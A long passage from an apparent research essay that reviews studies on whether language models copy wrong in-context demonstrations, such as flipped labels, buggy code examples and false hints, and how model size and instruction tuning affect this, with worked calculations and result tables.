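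The example also assumes that the reader can always tell a good review from a bad one. If a model judges only 65% of reviews correctly, close to GPT-J's average accuracy after correct demonstrations, its own answers will match about a third of the flipped labels. Each label that looks flipped then multiplies the odds that the labels are flipped by only about 1.6, and the model would need around 50 flipped demonstrations to switch to the flipped labeling. A model that seems anchored to its training may therefore just not be very good at the task.

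Real models seem to change more slowly than the reader in the example. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that wrong final answers barely affected accuracy when the prompt contained only four or five demonstrations. However, those demonstrations kept their correct reasoning steps, so each one also contained evidence for the ordinary task.

Another assumption is that every demonstration counts equally, but Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to the most recent ones. If a model used only the last six of 40 half-correct demonstrations, at least five of those six would be flipped in about 9% of prompts, enough to favour the flipped labels. This weighting could therefore explain part of GPT-J's loss, but it is only sensible if the task is likely to change partway through a prompt.

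The argument about half-correct labels is also weaker for long prompts. After 14 demonstrations, a reader who suspects random labels still gives the true label a probability of 68%. After 40, the reader is almost certain that the labels are random, and the true label leads by only about one part in a million. Small errors in a model's estimates could easily erase that lead. GPT-J's loss came from prompts with 40 demonstrations, so it is weaker evidence of bad inference than the same loss in a shorter prompt.

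### Flipped labels compared with A and B

Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-J's middle layers favoured the true answer when the flipped labels were real words, but not when they were the letters A and B. Accuracy declined in the later layers with both kinds of label. They made this comparison only on film reviews.

The difference between the two kinds of label does not show that the final answer is a mistake. A person who has agreed to call good reviews "Negative" might also think of "Positive" first and then correct themselves. The later layers could be replacing a right answer with a wrong one or carrying out the task as the demonstrations define it, and the middle layers would look the same in both cases.

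### Asking again after wrong answers

Another approach is to keep the wrong answers the same and change the instructions. A researcher did this with GPT-3.5, an early chat model, to look for "incorrectness cascades", in which wrong answers lead to more wrong answers. The researcher preregistered the study, publishing its design and planned analysis before collecting data. *I was wrong simulator theory is real*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announced corrected results after the first version turned out to contain a bug.

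Each question offered two words, as in "Apples are (red/blue)". Before the final question, the model saw up to ten other questions with wrong answers, presented as its own earlier replies. The researcher tried ten versions of the opening instructions, with 100 random sets of questions for each combination of instructions and number of wrong answers.

With no added instruction, the model rarely answered wrongly after one or two wrong examples, but it answered wrongly about 70% of the time after ten. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the model must have been following the pattern of false answers on at least some questions. In the Bayesian example, going from 1 in 1,000 to 70% in ten steps would require each wrong answer to multiply the odds by about 2.2 instead of 9.

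Adding "You always answer questions correctly" made little difference, and neither did asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers or telling the model that it was highly intelligent. The quoted sentence is a weak test of whether instructions can make a model answer truthfully, because it describes the model instead of giving an order, and the wrong answers in the conversation contradict the description.

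The model behaved differently when the instructions made wrong answers part of the task. One version told it to be consistent with its earlier answers, whether right or wrong. Another told it to choose between a character who always answers correctly and one who never does. In both cases, the share of wrong answers rose quickly and stayed above 90% once the conversation contained four wrong answers. When the instructions said that the model always answers incorrectly, more than 95% of its answers were wrong from the start. The model could evidently distinguish these requests from a request for correct answers, but it still drifted towards wrong answers when nobody had asked for them.

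The bug turned out to be informative. Chat models receive each message with a role: the system role for general instructions, the user role for the person, and the assistant role for the model's own replies. In the first version, the researcher had accidentally sent the earlier wrong answers as system messages. Apart from the version that told the model to answer incorrectly, wrong answers then never exceeded 14%. After the correction, they exceeded 60% under every instruction when the conversation contained ten. The same wrong answers apparently had much more influence when they looked like the model's own, although the bug also made the conversation look unusual, which may have contributed. (A follow-up, *Study 1b this one weird trick does not cause incorrectness*, reported that the model still strongly preferred true answers in true-or-false questions, but the researcher retracted it because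 of faulty code.)

### Prompts that ask for the right answer

Code provides a clearer test because a program's description can make it obvious that an example is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model, on 158 programming problems. Each prompt began with three solved problems, whose solutions were either all correct or all subtly buggy. One of the three was to list the planets between two given planets, and its description says that Earth and Mercury should give Venus. The buggy solution works only when the planet nearer the Sun comes first, so it fails the example in its own description.

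Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy examples. Some prompts also included the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs", which makes clear whether to follow the examples or the task description when they disagree, but it helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classes the result as unwanted imitation and attributes it to the training data, where buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code.

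Wrong answers can still make later models less accurate when the task is explicit. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words paired with numbers, then showed them one word at a time and asked them to keep a running total. They then replaced some of the earlier totals with wrong ones. The more totals they corrupted, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth step, even for three models with more than 200 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first. The score depended only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an earlier error did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Because the instructions had specified the task, the models had no good reason to infer a different one from the errors.

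Asking the models to check their earlier totals had mixed results. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the checking used up their context window and their accuracy later collapsed. Removing older turns from the conversation worked better for Gemma 3 12B. This was possible because each new total depends only on the previous one.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repeat a wrong answer when a user asks the same question again. They inserted wrong answers as the model's earlier replies, then repeated the question. On 43 problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37% in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who repeats a question is unlikely to want the same wrong answer, so it is hard to explain these losses as the models inferring a different task from the wrong answers. The coding results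 are less useful here because Nam and colleagues chose problems that each model had already failed.

Seven open models answered difficult science questions with four options each. Before answering each question, they saw the same randomly chosen wrong answer to it five times. Between 65% and 94% of their errors matched that answer, whereas random errors would match it only a third of the time. The models were clearly copying, but repeating an answer to the same question is easier than applying a false rule to a new one.

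The source of the wrong answer mattered in this study too. On controversial claims, the models reversed their usual position in 28% of answers when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when the user expressed it.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) separates following the prompt from ordinary error by sorting answers into those that match reality, those that match a misleading context, and all others. In Qwen3 base models, demonstrations were the main source of the misleading effect. *MIR-Bench* (2025) tested whether 15 models could infer patterns from 64 to 1,024 examples, with up to three quarters of them wrong. Some prompts did not mention the errors, some said that there were errors, and some gave the exact number. The researchers concluded that models are quite robust to wrong examples in this kind of task. These models had far more examples to compare than those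 that Jiao and colleagues misled with a single wrong demonstration.

### When a drop in accuracy is a vulnerability

The Codex researchers say that a model's behaviour conflicts with what its user wants if the model can produce the answer the user prefers and can recognise when the user wants it, yet produces a different one. They showed that Codex could write better code by giving it better examples, but they only assumed that it could recognise a request for correct code, reasoning that it would be easy to train a model to do so. The GPT-3.5 study has more direct evidence of this kind of recognition, since that model's answers changed with the instructions.

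To show that a model imitated wrong demonstrations, a test must find that it does better on the same questions when the demonstrations are correct. The inputs in the two prompts should also be the same, because a fall in accuracy after a change to the prompt is not enough to show that the model imitated an error. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of demonstrations while keeping every example correct, and accuracy still fell substantially in sentiment classification, logical reasoning and maths problems.

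The prompt must also give good reason to expect the true answer, such as a clear instruction, a description that exposes the errors, or labels that don't favour the false rule. Researchers can call the failure imitation only if they show that the wrong answers match the demonstrated error more often than ordinary mistakes would.

The flipped-label gaps in Kossen and colleagues' main experiment don't meet this standard, because the prompts contained no instruction and all the labels followed the flipped rule. Codex's extra bugs come much closer, especially when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code despite the buggy examples. Krishna Kumar's results fall in between, since he asked for the sentiment of a review but didn't specify what to do if the examples disagreed. When a prompt includes a statement that the labels are reversed, as in some of Kossen and colleagues' prompts,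 the flipped label is the right answer, and a model that gives the ordinary one has failed the task.

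## Whether larger models imitate more

The main evidence that larger models are more likely to follow wrong demonstrations comes from Wei and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that small models ignored flipped labels while large ones adopted them. If the pattern is general, the weakness gets worse as models improve. Later tests support a rise in imitation with size within some model families, but not a fixed size at which imitation begins. Some apparent increases occur because larger models have more accuracy to lose.

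### Flipped labels from 350 million to 540 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues tested several families of models. The four GPT-3 models seem to have 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the largest PaLM model has 540 billion. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers had to assume that the later and more capable ones were larger.

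The researchers used 100 questions from each of six two-class datasets. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations, 16 per class, and the researchers flipped 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the demonstration labels. They scored the answers against the true labels.

The small models' accuracy stayed nearly flat as the share of flipped labels rose, and often did not drop below 50% even when every label was wrong. The largest models' accuracy fell far below 50%. PaLM's dropped as low as 31%, and that of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

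These two figures give a rough idea of how often text-davinci-002 followed the flip. Suppose it either follows the flip or ignores it on each question, and makes ordinary mistakes equally often in both cases. It is then right on 90.3% of the questions where it ignores the flip and on 9.7% of those where it follows it. If s is the share of questions on which it follows the flip:

90.3 × (1 − s) + 9.7 × s = 22.5

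The solution is s = 0.84, so the model copied the wrong rule on about 84% of questions if it ignored the flip on the rest. If it guessed on the rest instead, the share would be about 68%.

Wei and colleagues describe overriding a prior as an emergent ability, meaning one that appears only in models above a certain size. But they count a model as able to do this only if its accuracy falls below 50%, which can make a gradual change look sudden. For example, two models might both score 80% with correct labels. If one follows the flipped labels on 40% of questions and the other on 60%, they score 56% and 44%, and only the second counts as able to override its prior.

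### Why 175 billion parameters were not enough

When every label was flipped, the GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to about chance but not below it. Wei and colleagues therefore classify all four as small, including the one with 175 billion parameters. The claim that only large models follow flipped labels is partly circular, because Wei and colleagues use that behaviour to decide which models count as large.

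Much smaller models have since done what GPT-3 did not. Llama 2 70B learned to follow flipped labels on film reviews in the experiments of Kossen and colleagues, although from much longer prompts. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Krishna Kumar tested, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, yet it fell well below guessing on film reviews after only eight flipped demonstrations. (Krishna Kumar nevertheless summarises the earlier work as showing that GPT-3-sized models can adopt flipped labels and smaller ones cannot.)

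Parameter count alone therefore can't be the cause. The families also differ in the amount and kind of text they learned from, and InstructGPT was also trained to follow instructions. Any of these differences could affect how readily a model picks up a rule from its prompt. The PaLM models differ only in size, so they are good evidence that size itself matters, but they can't show how much of the difference between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 comes from size.

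### Learning labels that have no meaning

Wei and colleagues used labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", to check whether small models ignore flipped labels only because they can't learn any pairing of inputs and labels from a prompt.

Replacing the ordinary labels with unrelated ones lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On RTE, the sentence-inference task, PaLM 8B and 62B scored close to chance, and PaLM 540B scored well above it. On both RTE and the hate speech task, two Codex models scored near chance, while the most capable Codex model, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%. Adding demonstrations also helped larger models more than smaller ones.

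The next experiment tested Codex models on numbers instead of language. The prompts contained lists of 16 numbers, each labelled according to whether a hidden weighted sum of its numbers was above or below a threshold. The largest model beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and the others by no more than 9.

On the harder tasks, then, small models seem robust partly because they can't learn from the prompt. A model that can't learn that "foo" goes with one kind of sentence pair is unlikely to learn a reversed rule for the same pairs. This doesn't explain everything, because small models did better than chance with unrelated labels on film reviews, financial news and subjective sentences, so they could learn something from those examples. On these datasets, a preference for the ordinary meaning of the labels probably helped keep their answers from flipping.

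Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied the same distinction in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They call the use of existing knowledge task recognition. For example, a model sees film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", and works out which familiar task to do. Task learning is picking up a new pairing of inputs and labels from the demonstrations. They measured recognition by giving the models random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removing any wording that described the task. They also changed which symbol stood for which class from one prompt to the next, because the models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

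Across 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly the same regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply with model size, though less steeply for tasks like RTE than for sentiment. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did as well with numbers as labels as they did with correct ordinary labels.

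The largest GPT-3 model could learn a new pairing when the labels had no meaning of their own, so its failure to reverse "positive" and "negative" in the flipped-label test was probably not due to a general inability to learn from prompts. It may have needed more evidence to overcome the words' usual meaning.

Pan and colleagues conclude that task recognition does not improve with model size, but their random-label test may miss an improvement. A larger model may recognise the task better but also learn more from the random labels, which would mislead it more. These effects could cancel out, leaving accuracy about the same across model sizes.

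Recognition and learning may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. They also combined two small models, which together outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters. The balance between the two abilities seems to matter as well as the number of parameters.

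### A theory of why larger models take in more noise

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation based on two simplified transformers. The simpler one has a single attention head and does the same kind of arithmetic task that Cheng and colleagues used. It has to infer hidden weights from the demonstrations and use them to predict a weighted sum.

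After M demonstrations, with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, the model's prediction for a new input x is:

prediction = (1 ÷ M) × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ · Ux)

The term xᵢ · Ux measures how similar a demonstration is to the new input. Demonstrations that resemble the input push the prediction towards their own answers. The matrix U, which the model learns in training, determines which features count towards the similarity.

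Some features vary a lot between inputs and others hardly at all. Shi and colleagues compare the first kind to informative words such as "positive" and "negative", and the second to words such as "even" and "just". They measure model size by the rank of U, the number of independent features the model can use, and prove that the best model of rank r keeps only the r features that vary most. It keeps these because they account for most of the variation in the answers during training. A larger model treats those features the same way but also uses less important ones.

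The next step is to add random noise to the answers in the prompt. If the training prompts were long, the model's average squared error is approximately:

error ≈ missed + [(r + 1) × kept + r × missed + r × noise] ÷ M

"Kept" is the part of the answers' variance that comes from features the model uses, "missed" is the part from features it drops, and "noise" is the variance of the errors in the demonstrations. A larger r helps the model by reducing the missed part. But the model has to estimate the effect of every feature it uses from the same M demonstrations, so each extra feature also adds error.

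Suppose only two features matter and the true answers have a variance of 1. One model uses just those two features, while a larger one uses ten. With 16 demonstrations, the formula gives these errors:

| Model | Correct answers in the prompt | Noise with a variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 2 features | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Uses 10 features | 0.69 | 1.31 |

With noisy answers, the larger model does worse than if it ignored the prompt and always predicted zero, which would give an error of 1. This result assumes that the smaller model covers every relevant feature. If the answers also depended on features the smaller model leaves out, the larger model could do better.

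The other simplified transformer has several attention heads and classifies inputs by whether two hidden features match. Shi and colleagues measure its size by the number of heads. In one of their examples, a model with four heads covers two important features, and a model with eight heads covers all eight features. The average squared noise from irrelevant features is half as large in the smaller model as in the larger one.

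The theory plausibly explains why larger models could be more sensitive to random errors, but not why they follow a consistent flip. In the prediction formula above, reversing the sign of every answer yᵢ reverses the sign of the prediction, whatever the rank of U, so small and large models would copy a complete flip equally well. In the classification model, every head has a counterpart with opposite weights, so reversing all the labels leaves the output unchanged at both sizes. Neither theoretical model includes a prior that "positive" means favourable, which small language models seem to rely on when they ignore flipped labels.

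In the formula, noise does less harm as the number of demonstrations, M, grows, because random errors average out. Flipped labels, however, usually do more harm as the prompt gets longer.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used five two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt and 1,000 test prompts per dataset, and repeated each evaluation five times. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, while the small ones rarely scored below chance. The experiments reproduce the main finding of Wei and colleagues on open models, though they are stronger evidence for the size trend than for the theory.

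To test the theory more directly, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and measured how strongly the final layer's attention linked the label to each part of the text. In Llama 2 13B, attention linked the label mainly to the review, whereas in the 70B model it linked the label to both the review and the added sentence. This fits the idea that larger models take in more features, but the experiment compared only two models and measured attention to an irrelevant sentence, not copying of a wrong label.

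### Larger gaps without more copying

Larger models can have wider accuracy gaps just because they start from higher accuracy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide a clear example in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*. They gave three models 16 labelled examples from each of six datasets, either as demonstrations in a prompt or as fine-tuning data, then replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. The table shows the models' average macro-F1 scores and the gaps calculated from them.

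| Model | Prompt: correct labels | Prompt: all wrong | Gap | Fine-tuning: correct labels | Fine-tuning: all wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion) | 37.9 | 29.4 | 8.5 | 47.1 | 28.9 | 18.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 40.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 45.6 | 28.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.9 | 44.8 | 25.4 | 19.4 |

The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels, based mainly on comparing two gaps between scores after correct and wrong labels, 8.5 and 17.9 points. But GPT-2 XL, the middle-sized model, has the smallest gap. GPT-J and GPT-2 Large have the same score after wrong labels, so GPT-J's wider gap comes entirely from its higher score after correct ones.

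The two-class tasks provide slightly better evidence of a size effect. Both models scored about 54 on these tasks with correct labels, and wrong labels lowered GPT-J to 37.8 and GPT-2 Large to 41.1. This gap of about 3 points is small, given that the scores with correct labels varied by 13 to 17 points.

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce whatever labels it gets, so it shows how much performance a model loses when it has to learn from the same wrong labels. That loss was similar at all three model sizes. When the wrong labels were in prompts instead, the two GPT-2 models lost less than half as much as in fine-tuning, while GPT-J lost almost as much. GPT-J therefore seems to have learned more from its demonstrations, whether they were right or wrong.

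Liu concludes that larger models are more strongly affected when all the demonstrations carry the same label, but this result has a similar problem. The accuracy gap between balanced and identical labels grew from 53 points for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 69 for Qwen3.5-4B because the larger model did better with balanced labels. Both models scored 1% or less with identical labels. Between Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, the gap shrank slightly, from 51 to 48 points, and the 3B model was the only one of the six models to score noticeably above 1% with identical labels.

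The flipped-label gaps that Halawi and colleagues measured don't rise steadily with model size. GPT-J had a wider gap than the larger GPT-NeoX, and starting accuracy can't explain the difference, because the two models scored within 4 points of each other with correct labels. But the models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### False hints and misleading examples

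Larger models seem better at resisting false hints, a different kind of wrong information. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) added a false hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" when the answer was B. They compared a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral families. The questions came from nine collections covering general knowledge, common sense, science and mathematics.

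Every model lost accuracy, but the larger model in each family lost a smaller share of it. This share is the loss divided by the original accuracy, which favours models that start higher. A fall from 80% to 75% is a loss of 6.25%, while a fall from 60% to 55% is a loss of 8.33%. But the smaller models also tended to lose more in absolute terms, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

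Larger models still responded to the prompt. All eight models scored close to 100% when the hint was true. When the instructions asked for a wrong answer, the larger model complied more often, except with Gemma.

These results are compatible with the flipped-label experiments. A false hint is a single claim about one question, and a model that knows the answer can recognise that the claim is wrong. Thirty-two flipped demonstrations follow a consistent rule, which the user may want the model to apply. A more capable model could be better both at rejecting the hint and at learning the rule. Larger models gave more wrong answers when the prompt asked for them, which supports this reading. The results may also differ because these models were instruction-tuned, whereas much of the clearest evidence on flipped labels and size comes from base models.

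Other work looks for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Ian McKenzie, the main organiser of a public contest to find such tasks, describes the results in a keynote abstract for the *Workshop on the Scaling Behavior of Large Language Models* (2024). He lists four likely causes, one of which is demonstrations that are correct but misleading. For example, a prompt might ask whether various bets were wise, and every wise bet in the demonstrations might happen to win. The labels are right, but they also fit the false rule that a winning bet is a wise one. A model that adopts this rule makes an error that is related to copying wrong labels but not the same.

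McKenzie adds that the contest's tasks helped researchers discover cases where performance falls as models grow and then recovers. Liu cites later work that found such a recovery at 540 billion parameters. A decline across a few model sizes is therefore weak evidence of how a larger model will perform. The same is true for flipped labels, since a more capable model might learn the reversed rule and also judge that the user probably made a mistake.

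### Comparisons within newer model families

Kossen and colleagues found that the larger model in each of the Llama 2 and Falcon families was much better at following the flipped labels on film reviews, but that size made little difference on news topics.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) compares four Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models read 12 labelled sentences and classified another by topic, language, sentiment or whether it was a question. Each prompt appeared once with ordinary labels and once with the two labels swapped. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrated label's probability and the other label's. A margin of 0 means the two labels were equally probable, and 0.7 means the demonstrated label was about twice as probable.

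With ordinary labels, the demonstrations and the meaning of the words favour the same answer, so their effects add up. With flipped labels, they favour opposite answers, so their effects offset each other. Half the sum of the two margins therefore measures the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the effect of word meaning.

| Model | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, flipped labels | Effect of demonstrations | Effect of word meaning |
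|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the flipped label and the ordinary one were equally probable. In the 8B model, the flipped label was nearly three times as probable as the ordinary one on a typical prompt. The effect of word meaning also grew with size, but the effect of the demonstrations grew faster, so weaker priors do not explain why the larger models followed the flip.

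The change was gradual, which supports the suspicion that the sudden appearance reported by Wei and colleagues partly results from the 50% cut-off. It also happened at sizes they would have counted as small. However, the margin for the 1.7B model could be due to chance, and an average margin doesn't show how often a model gave the flipped label.

Gao and Gao then looked for the attention heads responsible by removing heads one at a time from the upper half of each model and measuring the change in the margin. Some heads, which they call readers, find demonstrations from the same class as the question and copy their labels. Removing a reader lowers the margin. Others, which they call brakes, suppress a label, and removing one raises the margin.

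The combined effect of the readers grew from 2.1 in the smallest model to 5.9 in the largest. The brakes that held back the ordinary meaning of the words also became stronger, from 1.7 to 4.0. Of everything the researchers counted, the strength of these brakes rose most closely with the flipped-label margin. A larger model might follow wrong labels more because it is better at finding the matching demonstrations and suppressing the usual answer. However, four models are too few to establish the cause, since many things change together as a model grows. The researchers had predicted that the combined effect of all the brakes would rise with each increase in model size, but it fell between 4B and 8B.

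Even the very small models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, picked up flipped labels to some extent.

Imitation of wrong labels has therefore risen with model size in simple classification tests of PaLM, Llama and Qwen3 base models. However, the Qwen3 comparison stops at 8 billion parameters, and the tests of larger models use families from 2023 or earlier. There seems to be no flipped-label comparison across sizes for the leading models of 2026, and outside researchers could hardly run one where developers don't publish model sizes. Jiao and colleagues' experiments with a single wrong demonstration also stop at 8 billion parameters. Results on sentiment labels are weak evidence about wrong worked solutions or buggy code, where a user is more likely to make a consistent mistake by accident.

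## Whether instruction tuning or reasoning training protects

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, so results for base models may not carry over to the models most people use. Instruction tuning could teach a model what users normally want, and a reasoning model could detect that its examples are wrong before it answers. But a model trained to follow instructions might also imitate wrong examples more closely.

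### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

In the cleanest comparison, Wei and colleagues gave the same flipped-label prompts to PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. When every label was flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Flan-PaLM also scored higher than PaLM at every size and on all five datasets. Each average covers about 500 questions, with a standard error of roughly 2 points, so a difference of 19 points or more is too large to be sampling noise.

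A model that scores near chance when the labels are flipped can still be copying the flip often. Suppose a model scores 90% with correct labels and, on any given question, either copies the flip or ignores it. If its score falls to 31%, it copies the flip on about 74% of questions, and if it falls to 50%, it copies on half. Tuning clearly made PaLM follow the flip less, but a tuned model at 50% would still have lost 40 points.

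Flan-PaLM nevertheless learned meaningless labels better than PaLM did. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched PaLM 62B. On film reviews, it beat PaLM 8B by 28 points. The advantage was smaller in the larger models.

Both results can be true because the meaning of the label words has no effect when the labels are foo and bar, but works against the demonstrations when the labels are flipped. If tuning strengthens the effects of both the demonstrations and word meaning, but the effect of word meaning more, the model will do better with foo and bar and follow flipped labels less.

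The next table shows this with invented numbers. The first two rows use the same logarithmic scale as Gao and Gao's margins for Qwen3.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of demonstrations | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Effect of word meaning | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Probability of the right answer, ordinary labels | 97% | Over 99% |
| Probability of the right answer, foo and bar | 88% | 95% |
| Probability of the true label, flipped labels | 38% | 50% |

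In the base model, the demonstrations outweigh word meaning by 0.5, so the flipped label is more probable. In the tuned model, the two effects cancel out. Wei and colleagues likewise conclude that tuning improved Flan-PaLM's ability to learn pairings from a prompt but strengthened its use of prior knowledge more.

The explanation doesn't fit every dataset. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, PaLM 8B scored 23 points higher than Flan-PaLM 8B at learning the labels foo and bar. The tuned model may resist flipped labels on that task partly because it learns less from the prompt. Flan-PaLM also scored close to 0% on most datasets when it saw only one foo example and one bar example. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50% on the two-class tasks, so the model was probably answering with some other word, as Wei and colleagues suspect.

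### Tuned models that still follow the flip

OpenAI also tuned text-davinci-002 on instructions, yet its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label in the prompt was flipped. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist imitating wrong answers.

Tuning could still have helped a little. If the untuned model had the same accuracy with correct labels and copied every flipped label, it would have scored 9.7%, so tuning could have raised the score by about 13 points at most, which is less than the difference between PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

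The GPT-3 models can't substitute for the missing untuned version, because they may differ from the InstructGPT models in more than tuning. The largest GPT-3 model also did no better than guessing on duplicate questions (QQP) and sentence inference (RTE) even with correct labels, while the largest InstructGPT model scored above 80% on both. Flipped labels could hardly lower GPT-3's accuracy on these tasks, so a small loss there is not evidence about the effect of tuning.

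A smaller InstructGPT model behaved much more like Flan-PaLM. On film reviews, text-curie-001 could learn a new pairing from the prompt, using the labels foo and bar with about 94% accuracy. But it gave the flipped label for only about a fifth of the reviews, a score 74 points lower. Models sold under the same name can therefore differ sharply in how often they follow flipped labels, perhaps because of their size, although OpenAI may also have tuned them differently.

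In Krishna Kumar's results, the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 10 points higher on film reviews than the base version after eight demonstrations with flipped labels. Assuming each model answered as it would have without the flip whenever it didn't copy the flipped labels, the base model copied them on 65% of reviews and the tuned model on 53%.

Tuning seems to have helped modestly here. Part of the difference may come from the instruction at the top of the prompts, which should influence a tuned model more than an untuned one.

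### What the models practised on

The tuning data might explain why Flan-PaLM and text-davinci-002 behaved so differently. Flan-PaLM's developers trained it on language tasks phrased as instructions, some with demonstrations in the prompt, and the answers were ordinary words. In these prompts, the demonstrations don't conflict with the meaning of the labels, so a model can do well by relying on meaning alone. MetaICL, which barely reacted to wrong labels in the experiments of Min and colleagues, had similar training.

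Training on human feedback, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT, might instead reward a model for working out what a particular user wants, including an unusual labelling scheme. This is a guess, and to test it researchers would have to tune the same base model each way and then flip the labels.

A narrower possibility is that Flan-PaLM had already been trained on the test tasks with their ordinary labels. The original Flan method turned 62 public datasets into instructions, which probably overlap somewhat with a benchmark as common as SST-2. Training on film reviews would strengthen the link between praise and the word "positive" without making the model more resistant to wrong demonstrations in general.

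Indirect evidence supports such an effect. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on 37 of the Flan datasets. Their Llama 2 13B model did best on tasks from the tuning data, less well on related tasks and worst on unfamiliar ones.

Models tuned on data closer to two sentence-inference tasks consistently did better than models tuned on more distant data, but the trend was not statistically significant. None of these tests used wrong labels, so they show only that tuning helps most on tasks similar to those it covered.

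Flan-PaLM resisted the flipped labels better than PaLM on all five datasets, so overlap can explain the whole result only if the tuning data covered all five tasks or close relatives of them. Otherwise, the resistance spread to tasks outside the tuning data. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by sorting the datasets by whether Flan-PaLM had trained on them, but they did not.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that a tuned model's scores across tasks correlate with its base model's few-shot scores. On their hardest tasks, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models could not. If tuning mostly redirects abilities a model already has, a tuned model can probably still pick up a false rule from demonstrations. However, they gave the tuned models no demonstrations, so they did not measure how tuning changes a model's response to demonstrations.

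### Five wrong labels in four tuned models

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, gave models prompts with five demonstrations, all labeled wrongly, and averaged the results over five random selections of demonstrations. They tested four instruction-tuned models: an early version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. They call gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct "GPT-3", but it is not the base model of that name.

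On film reviews, correct demonstrations raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 4.4 points over its zero-shot score, and wrong ones still raised it by 3.8. For the model labeled GPT-3, correct demonstrations raised accuracy by 5.6 points and wrong ones lowered it by 5.0. The next table gives the accuracy gap in points for all nine datasets, with negative numbers where the model did better with wrong labels.

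| Dataset | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 Instruct | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.6 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| WNLI | −3.9 | −3.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| RTE | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Medical question pairs | 0.5 | −1.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| MRPC | −1.1 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | (not tested) |
| Hate speech on a forum | 0.2 | −5.0 | −1.9 | (not tested) |
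| News topics (AG News) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Question types (TREC) | 9.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 15.4 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

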